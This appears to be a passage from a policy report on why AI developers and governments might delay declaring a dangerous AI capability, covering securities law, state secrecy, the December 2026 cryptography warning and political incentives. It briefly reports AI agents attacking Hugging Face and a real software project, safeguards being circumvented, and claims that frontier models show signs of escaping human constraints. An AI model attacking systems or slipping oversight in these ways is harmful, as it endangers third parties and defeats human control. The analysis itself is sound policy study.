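AI developers probably also tend to withhold bad news, and they can do so for longer. A manager who hides poor sales gains a few months at most, because the next earnings report will reveal them. Developers have no equivalent deadline for disclosing that an unreleased model has become dangerous. But a dangerous model is usually also an impressive one, so a developer has more reason to announce it in some form than a manager has to announce poor sales. The accounting studies suggest that the developer would publicize the model's capabilities and withhold the danger.

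### Laws that require disclosure

A company faces the greatest legal risk from staying silent when it sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, its registration statement must include the material facts that the law requires and any others needed to keep it from misleading buyers. Buyers can sue over a false statement or an omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defense.

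A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should judge the materiality of events that may never happen by weighing their probability against the size of their effect. A 3% chance of a ban that would halve Anthropic's value amounts to an expected loss of 1.5%, or about $26 billion, so the company couldn't safely leave it out of its disclosures just because it was unlikely. The test counts only what investors could lose, so a danger isn't more material because it would harm the public far more than the company.

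Along with METR's findings, these rules may help explain why Anthropic made statements about its research acceleration threshold in quick succession in November. The company was about to sell $81 billion of shares to people who could sue over anything important it had left out. Nine days before trading began, it declared that it had met the threshold. Investors may have liked the news, since a company whose research is going twice as fast has more to sell. The stock market therefore gave Anthropic less reason to delay that particular acknowledgement than one might expect.

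Companies also get sued for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+, and kept quiet about it for months. Meanwhile, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Anthropic, which seems to have learned this lesson, wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

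After the sale, companies have more legal room to stay silent. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court also ruled that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to speak. In 2024 it confirmed that investors can't use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, though they can still sue over a half-truth. A listed company must publish quarterly reports and announce certain events within days, but a jump in its models' capabilities is not one of those events. If a company's tests are alarming but inconclusive, its lawyers may well advise it to say nothing rather than make an incomplete statement.

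Since 2023 the SEC has applied a stricter rule to computer break-ins. Listed companies must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and they must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The attorney general can postpone the report by 30 days if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then by another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases by 60 more. Any delay beyond those 120 days would require an exemption from the SEC.

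The rule would probably cover an AI agent that broke into its own developer's research computers, if the damage was material, but it would not cover a model that had only gained the ability to do so. It did not apply to OpenAI's incidents in July because OpenAI was still a private company. It has applied to Anthropic only since the company's listing.

### What follows an admission

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, four months after the company acknowledged it. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bernie Sanders, summarizing the suit with approval, said OpenAI had endangered the public by "knowingly building artificial intelligence models without safeguards", according to Direct Message News.

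A lawyer might fear a declaration because it could become evidence against the company. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. If a company formally declares its model dangerous, keeps selling it, and someone gets hurt, the declaration can help prove that the harm was foreseeable and that the company knowingly sold a dangerous model.

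The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A company reading that news might publish fewer incident reports.

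Neither case punishes disclosure itself. California's complaint is about the safeguards, and the state could have brought the same case if Hugging Face had revealed the attack first. The FTC's power over deceptive practices can favor disclosure, because it covers companies that reassure customers about problems they know exist. A company's decision to disclose depends on how likely it is to be caught if it stays silent.

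Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting an incident costs a company $2 billion in lawsuits and investigations, while hiding it costs $10 billion if the truth comes out later. Silence is cheaper as long as

chance of discovery × 10 < 2

A company is financially better off staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 20%. That chance is close to 100% for an attack on another company, such as the one on Hugging Face, but may be only a few percent for a worrying test result on an unreleased model. Tougher penalties for concealment would help, but at a 2% chance of discovery they would have to reach $100 billion to remove the incentive to stay silent.

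Lawsuits raise the chance that a hidden danger will become known, because they let plaintiffs demand internal documents. This makes it riskier for a company to hide a danger that its staff have written down. But it also gives the company a reason not to write the danger down, or not to run the test at all, because it would then have no record to disclose.

### What share prices can show

Share prices in 2026 provide very little evidence of how much investors punish warnings. Anthropic was private when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and when it called for a pause option in June, and OpenAI was private when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so neither company had a public share price that could react to these disclosures.

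Anthropic's rising valuation at least shows that the warnings didn't scare investors away. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at almost $1 trillion in early June, and the offer price in November implied about $1.5 trillion. Between those dates, a researcher resigned in public protest, and the company warned investors of extinction and declared that it had met its threshold. But its revenue was also growing very quickly, and nobody knows how much higher the price would have been without the warnings.

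Even ordinary business news lowered Anthropic's valuation. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets marked the company down by about 4% when its slower third-quarter growth became known, even though investors had already heard about its difficulties. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a $60 billion loss.

On 5 November, the day METR published its findings, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. The shared date is not evidence that METR's report contributed.

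Anthropic's first day of trading is also hard to interpret. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price while US indexes hit seven-month lows. The gain is weak evidence of investors' confidence, because companies often price new shares low enough to leave room for a rise, and traders had been betting on a gain of about 25%. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, notes that the company's value fell short of the $2 trillion once expected. Tangermann attributes the shortfall to investors' doubts about spending on data centers, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and an incoming Congress hostile to data centers, and does not treat the safety warnings as the cause.

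Anthropic's disclosure on 30 November that it had postponed a training run is a more promising case, because the company was public by then and the news was mainly about safety. To measure the disclosure's effect, researchers would have to compare Anthropic's share price with those of similar companies in the hours after the announcement. They would also have to do the same for later disclosures, because one price movement in a falling market would prove little.

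### Founders, staff and large shareholders

Outside investors can't simply order Anthropic to keep quiet. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors could not plausibly argue that the law required them to hide a danger to protect the share price.

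The founders have a lot of their own money at stake. Huamani reports that the listing raised Dario Amodei's net worth from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion. Amodei and the other founders have voluntarily pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If he keeps the pledge, a 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $450 million and his charities about $1.8 billion. The pledge greatly reduces the founders' selfish motive to protect the share price but leaves a charitable one, which they may feel more comfortable acting on.

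Anthropic's employees are in a similar position. According to Dina, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of the listing, and the company matches shares they pledge to charity. An employee who warned the public just before the listing would have put their own and their colleagues' money at risk. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the investor David Sacks said the share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated.

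People have less reason to hide bad news when they must hold their shares for longer. A manager who can sell next month gains by withholding bad news until then, but one who must wait three years will probably still own the shares when the truth emerges. Cheng, Cho and Kim's *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* studies this link by comparing managers whose pay takes more or less time to vest. Insider-trading law also gives employees who want to sell a reason to favor disclosure, because they can't legally trade while they know about an important discovery that the company hasn't announced.

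Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. At the closing price on the first day of trading, Google's stake was worth about $245 billion. Google might win customers if Anthropic restricted a dangerous model, but it would lose about $24.5 billion if Anthropic's shares fell 10%. A rival with a stake that large has less to gain from exposing Anthropic's problems than a rival with no stake.

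Ordinary savers now have a direct interest too, because Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Senator Elizabeth Warren had argued that the company's risks needed more scrutiny "before they become intertwined with the public capital markets".

A pension fund that owns shares in every large company has more reason than most investors to want an early declaration. If an AI model shut down banks and hospitals, the fund would lose money on its shares in the companies harmed as well as in the developer. But with two-fifths of the market tied to AI, the fund would also take a heavy loss on the day of the declaration, so it would welcome one only if it were confident that the warning was right.

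## How does national-security secrecy delay a declaration?

A government can make it a crime to reveal important facts that a company might otherwise disclose to avoid being sued by investors. Even the US rules that require listed companies to report cybersecurity breaches let the attorney general delay a report on national-security grounds. Officials often have a good reason to keep secret some of what they know about a dangerous AI system, but using that reason to hide the rest is a problem.

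### Method, existence and emergency

A state may want to hide how a dangerous capability works, that it exists, or that it has created an emergency. For example, if an AI model found a way to break a common type of encryption, the state might want to hide the mathematics of the attack, the fact that someone can break the encryption, or the fact that banks and hospitals need to replace that encryption soon.

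The case for hiding a method of breaking encryption is usually strong, because anyone who has it can attack at once, while a hospital can install new encryption without knowing how the old kind fails.

Hiding the attack's existence is harder to justify, because defenders can't start work until someone tells them to. Even a bare acknowledgement does help attackers, since a problem is more attractive to work on when it's known to have a solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile state would find the attack by itself in 24 months, that learning of its existence would double the speed of the search, and that defenders need 9 months to replace the encryption. If officials warn defenders immediately, the hostile state needs 12 months, and the defenders finish 3 months ahead of it. If officials wait 4 months, that margin shrinks to 1 month, and if they wait 6, it disappears.

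Waiting can still help if some defenders use the time to work quietly. If quiet work goes at a fraction *r* of the open pace, then after *m* months of secrecy

margin = 3 + *m* × (*r* − ½)

Secrecy therefore gains time only if quiet work is more than half as fast as open work. If the hint tripled the speed of the search, quiet work would need to be only more than a third as fast. Secrecy could gain time when the flaw is in one company's product, because that company can prepare the fix alone. It probably would not for encryption used across the internet, because too many organizations have to take part in the fix.

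Officials need a reason to keep the emergency secret beyond protecting the method. They might fear that the public reaction would do more harm than the danger, or believe that nobody could do anything useful. A government could announce that AI had doubled the pace of research at an American company, and call a meeting of decision-makers, without publishing any algorithms. METR came close to this in November, when it published its conclusions about Anthropic although the company had removed most of the best evidence for commercial reasons.

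The need to hide the method justifies hiding the emergency only when every useful instruction would reveal it. Even then, a government could warn a few defenders in confidence, but it could say little in public.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. In the NSA's published text, the agencies wrote that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the algorithms or give any evidence. Separately, the NSA advised operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind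 US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies backed the faster transition. A cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

The announcement was a warning rather than a declaration because it triggered no emergency powers and obliged no bank or hospital to act. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that they had made the discoveries. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

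Those dates would show how long the public waited. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the government had been privately discussing AI's progress on encryption since the summer, so the public warning came between ten weeks and six months after the talks began. But the early talks may have been about general progress rather than particular flaws. A date might reveal to a rival which model made the discovery, but it would help an attacker far less than the method would. Withholding the date keeps outsiders from judging whether anyone delayed.

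Some evidence favors the officials. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. The government had also been pushing for new encryption before the warning. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order in June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the whole migration.

### Acting in public on secret evidence

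The December warning shows that people can act on a secret finding if the remedy doesn't depend on its details. The new encryption standards use different mathematics from the flawed systems, so organizations could start replacing those systems without knowing what was wrong with them. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their transitions, according to the Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. These faster schedules are better evidence of concern than any wording, because migrating in a hurry is expensive.

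But the advice also revealed part of the secret. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other attempts to guess the flaw. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both main types of web encryption were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one standard curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than the public does.

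Valsorda may be wrong. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken the listed methods, and it does not currently approve any of them for those systems, which is reason enough to remove them. But foreign intelligence agencies can interpret the list as well as he can. A skilled adversary probably learns more from this kind of partial secrecy than the person who runs a hospital's computers does.

The public also struggled to judge how serious the problem was. The NSA's separate notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both this and the milder joint statement can be true. Adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so information that must stay secret for decades may be in danger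 even if nobody can attack a bank today. But readers had no evidence to work that out. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. By Saturday a US official was telling people they did not need to hoard food.

Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will rush their upgrades, which costs more and can disable important systems. Anthropic had handled another discovery differently that same week. Before publishing its research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, it showed the results to a panel of outside cryptographers, who then reported publicly that the attack did not threaten cryptography in use. A panel could also review secret findings and publicly vouch for their seriousness without describing the method. The agencies offered the public no such independent opinion on 2 December.

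### Fewer people who can object

Classification limits who can see the evidence, and therefore who can say that officials are waiting too long. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a right to a "first look" at significant findings. The NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further research to a small team working closely with the agency, according to Faisal's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* (2026). Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the flaws have had to promise secrecy, and would lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke.

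When secrecy limits how many people know about a danger, it is much less likely that anyone will object publicly to a delay. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one speaks up is 98%. With 10 people, it is 18%. If the threat of prosecution also cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of the 10 speaks up falls to 2%. Honest mistakes also last longer, because fewer people can notice them.

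The same secrecy can cover decisions about whole models. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Stopping a dangerous release may well protect the public. But an official finding that a model is too dangerous to release is close to declaring an emergency, and when only the government and the developer hear it, other developers, hospitals and Congress get no chance to prepare for the next model with the same abilities.

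The argument for this arrangement is that companies may report more if they can do it privately. That fits Ding's model, in which a confidential channel produced more reports and fewer accidents. VandeHei, who thinks the government's handling of encryption "seems like smart, proactive thinking", would presumably agree. However, Ding's channel sends reports to defenders who will fix the problem, while an intelligence agency may want to use the problem for other purposes.

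### A government that can use the discovery

A state that can secretly read its rivals' messages loses that advantage once they change their encryption. The NSA therefore has a reason to keep a software flaw secret, though it also has a duty to get it fixed. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the hacking tool built on it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England that had not yet installed the fix.

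Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The agency's conduct in December is evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, because it urged a migration that would end any use it was making of the flaws. Soghoian, who is no admirer of the agency, calls it the most useful source of technical information that week.

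One explanation is that the secret was losing its value. A flaw is worth keeping secret only while nobody else knows about it, and Reuters cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. A government would be more tempted to keep a capability secret if rivals could not copy it for years, or if it did more than read messages. If its companies had automated AI research, the government could use the result in weapons, intelligence and industry, and a public declaration would bring pressure to stop.

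### Theft, and what silence gives away

Foreign spies learn from an announcement which company has something worth stealing. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the American work on encryption, and that the administration asked the companies to pause that work. On 8 December the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

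If spies are already targeting these companies, an announcement adds little to the risk of theft. That risk is a good reason to delay the announcement for the weeks it might take to secure the model, but not to stay silent after that.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic's cryptography research back nearly two months, or about two-thirds of a 90-day lead if Chinese researchers kept working in the meantime. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Sam Altman of OpenAI sided with the government, saying it should decide who sees such work and when. The NSA then denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". Outsiders could not check how much research had stopped, because the terms of the pause were also secret.

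Keeping research secret can reveal that it exists, as happened with early atomic research. In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from their journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies later obtained much of the method too. Secrecy also kept objections inside the project from the public. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it did not reach President Truman before Hiroshima. Once the bomb's existence was obvious, the government found that it could publish an account of the project without the details needed to build a weapon. It released this account, the Smyth Report, which covered the project's physics and history,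 six days after Hiroshima. If American AI companies now stop publishing on a branch of cryptography, foreign mathematicians will probably notice, as Flyorov did.

### Sabotage and pre-emptive attack

The most serious argument for silence is that a rival state might respond to a declaration with force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may dominate them if it keeps control of the system and will endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project first, and they can do so by methods ranging from hacking that quietly spoils training runs to missile strikes on data centers. Since each power can do this to the others, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after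 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

A government that accepts this argument may be afraid to admit that one of its companies has made a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. But deterrence depends on whether rivals can see what they are deterring. Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to different kinds of projects. They also favor greater transparency, including inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary data center by mistake.

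In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that rivals can see enough of each other's AI projects for deterrence to work. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas an AI project can advance through better algorithms, which no satellite can photograph. A rival might miss a real advance or attack because of an imagined one. Peter Wildeford (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, also questions whether sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

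If the critics are right that sabotage achieves little, a government risks less by declaring an emergency. If they are right that rivals see little, a state with something to hide is safer staying silent, but rivals may attack a state that has nothing to hide because they wrongly suspect it.

A calculation with invented numbers helps to show when silence is safer. Suppose a rival would attack with a probability of 10% if the leading state announced its advance and carried on. If the rival discovered the advance through its spies, it would suspect a secret bid for dominance and attack with a probability of 30%. Silence is then safer only if

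chance of discovery × 30% < 10%

or in other words if the chance of discovery is below a third. Now suppose that the leading state announces the advance, pauses and lets inspectors in, and that this lowers the chance of attack to 2%. Silence is then safer only if the chance of discovery is below 7%. With foreign spies already targeting AI companies' staff, few governments could be that confident.

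The threat of sabotage thus gives a state reason to hide an advance it intends to exploit and to disclose one it is willing to halt. But a government could reassure its rival through a private diplomatic channel and tell its own citizens nothing, so fear of an attack can't by itself explain why the public isn't told.

### What players did in "Intelligence Rising"

Nobody has observed a real standoff of this kind, so researchers use games to study them. In "Intelligence Rising", teams play governments and technology companies over several rounds that span years of AI development. They choose what to research and what policies to adopt, and facilitators work out the consequences. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. The games were played over four years, all before the events of 2026.

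Races between the teams were destabilizing, and cybersecurity was often critical to who had the most advanced AI. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong incentives to compete. Unexpected crises could change a game abruptly.

These patterns suggest that fear of theft and sabotage comes naturally to people placed in such a race, but the patterns are weak evidence of what governments would do. The lessons come from the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled experiment. The facilitators also designed the game, so their rules may have shaped the results. For example, a rule that made hacking easy would produce a lot of hacking. Players lose nothing by starting a war in an afternoon's exercise, and they have no classified briefings, voters or generals to contend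 with. The games were also not built to test whether declaring a dangerous advance makes an attack more likely. To test that, researchers would have to run one scenario many times, changing only whether the leading team announces its advance, hides it successfully or gets caught hiding it.

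## Why would a government that has promised AI-led growth wait?

Secrecy can keep the public from learning what officials know about a dangerous AI system. Officials who have promised growth from AI may also be slow to accept the danger themselves.

A finance minister who has spent two years telling voters that AI will raise their incomes, citing the stock market as proof, would have reasons to wait if an adviser reported a dangerous capability jump. If the minister declared an emergency, opponents would replay the old speeches, and share prices might fall within minutes. If the emergency measures worked, most people would see the fall in share prices but not the harm that was prevented. Restrictions on the country's own companies might also let a rival state overtake them.

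Governments already face part of this problem with banks. A minister who says a bank is about to fail can cause the failure, so keeping quiet sometimes prevents the emergency. Keeping quiet about a dangerous AI model protects share prices but doesn't make the model safer.

An official also has less reason to declare an emergency if they expect to leave office soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that declaring would lower an official's public support by 10 points, and that presiding over a disaster after ignoring the danger would lower it by 50. If a real danger would certainly strike during the official's term, the official does better by declaring once the probability that the danger is real passes 20% (10 ÷ 50). If a real danger has only a 40% chance of striking before the official leaves, the expected loss from ignoring it falls to 20 points and the threshold rises to 50% (10 ÷ 20).

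An official who has denied the danger has to admit a mistake to declare an emergency, but will also take more blame if disaster comes. If such an official loses 15 by declaring and 70 by ignoring a real disaster, the declaration point in the second case is 54% (15 ÷ 28), only slightly higher than before. However, an official who thinks mainly about next week's headlines will worry much more about admitting the mistake than about being blamed for a later disaster.

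### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

The Trump White House promised in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that winning the AI race would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". By June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he added there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

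Six days later President Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he was responding to technology leaders who had asked for more government oversight. Stocks slipped that morning on the prospect of slower construction, which hints at how they might react to a declaration.

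Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), the investor Michael Burry thinks that AI construction is all that is holding up the US economy and that the administration therefore can't let it weaken. But Burry is famous for betting on falling prices, and neither he nor Basu can know what Trump privately believes.

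Trump may sincerely think the danger is imaginary, in which case he is not delaying to protect himself. That belief can still slow a declaration, because an adviser with alarming evidence would first have to tell him that a danger he considers a hoax is real.

The administration was already acting more cautiously than the posts suggested. On 29 September Trump said that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Bessent then told Axios that the government wanted "safe acceleration". He said that its reviews of new models were voluntary, but that it reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed on despite safety concerns. When asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well,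 then they should slow down" (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026).

Bessent also said people at the companies had to accept responsibility, but many of them were asking governments to impose restraint on everyone. Each side could therefore wait for the other and feel it was behaving reasonably.

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, leads it. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), as is the chairman of the FTC. Trump said the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump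 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The same officials must therefore keep America ahead and notice when doing so has become dangerous. The United States once gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar double role, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and Congress split the agency in 1974. But the task force also brings together officials who would see secret evidence and officials who can act on it, and it reports directly to the president, so it could help Trump declare an emergency quickly if he wanted to.

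In an interview broadcast on 8 November, five days after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails". He was open to working with Democrats on them but did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He wrongly said that China had no such restrictions. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for many generative AI services before the public can use them, although those rules largely concern political content.

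On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to the press pool reports quoted in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported the word as "globalist" instead of "robust" in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026).

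If Trump said "robust", he had largely taken back what he told CBS eleven days earlier. If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international rules and could still accept American ones. Either way, between September and November he went from denying the danger to saying that someone had to manage it. He did not declare an emergency, and the companies' accord remained voluntary.

### China and Britain

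In September, Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) described Europe and China as worried while Trump dismissed the concerns. But European governments and China's have also promised growth from AI.

China has attached numerical targets to its promises of AI-led growth. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" is supposed to be an important source of growth. At the Shenzhen summit President Xi Jinping called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", Prokerala reports.

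Official Chinese bodies discussed the danger despite these commitments. On 3 November the national planning agency, which coordinates the AI Plus plan, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

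A government can evidently promise growth from AI and still admit that AI might be catastrophic. But neither an essay nor a promise of future laws obliges anyone to act now. Both also suit a government that wants to build AI quickly under tighter state control. Brown reports that Beijing worries about AI weakening the party's control over information, and that China's spy chief warned in September of "cognitive" warfare against the government. Beijing might therefore act early against a model that spreads forbidden ideas, and late against one that only speeds up research at a favored Chinese company.

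One-party rule makes it easier both to declare an emergency and to wait. Chinese leaders face no opposition party that will use their old speeches against them, so they can change course with less embarrassment. They also control the press, so they can stay silent with less risk of being exposed.

Britain's government launched its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. It estimated that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade if the country fully embraced it, and promised to expand public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. In February it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but it had introduced no bill to create them by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill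 to stay in line with the Trump administration, so the economy was not their only concern.

Yet the same institute published the account of Claude Mythos 5 attacking a real software project. A testing body has less to lose from bad news than a finance ministry, because its job is to find problems. The institute can't declare a national emergency, but its reports make it harder for ministers to claim later that they weren't warned.

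### Has Washington punished companies for warning?

Anthropic warned investors of "political backlash" in its share-sale filing. The company had reason to expect backlash, but its most serious conflict with the government did not start with a safety warning.

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The cause was a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for airing the dispute in public. An appeals court in Washington later declined to suspend a related order.

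Export controls followed in the summer. ABC News reports that the government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. In September Trump said his administration had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If he was referring to the ban, he was objecting to what the model might do, not to what Anthropic had said about it.

The timing also counts against the idea that the government was punishing Anthropic for its best-known warning. Both actions came before 12 September, when chief executive Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development. Trump did attack him for it, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). But OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported Amodei's position, and the government took no comparable action against OpenAI in the next few weeks. Trump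 was hosting AI executives at the White House by the end of the month.

Anthropic's warnings had annoyed the administration before 2026. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. That hostility may have made officials harsher when the contract dispute began, though the public evidence can't show how much.

Other companies may be deterred even if the warnings played no part. Their lawyers can see that the developer the Pentagon labeled a risk was also one of the most outspoken, and they can advise caution without proving a connection. The temporary ban may worry them more. Suppose a developer expects to earn $5 billion from a model over the next six months and thinks a frank report to officials would raise the chance of a six-month ban from 5% to 25%. The report would cost it $1 billion on average. Even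 if the ban were justified, the developer would have a reason to describe the model in milder terms.

### Voters and blame

A politician can also lose support by ignoring a danger that voters fear. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a Gallup poll, 70% opposed AI data centers in their own area, and nearly half were strongly opposed. In November voters passed 46 of the 47 ballot measures restricting data centers.

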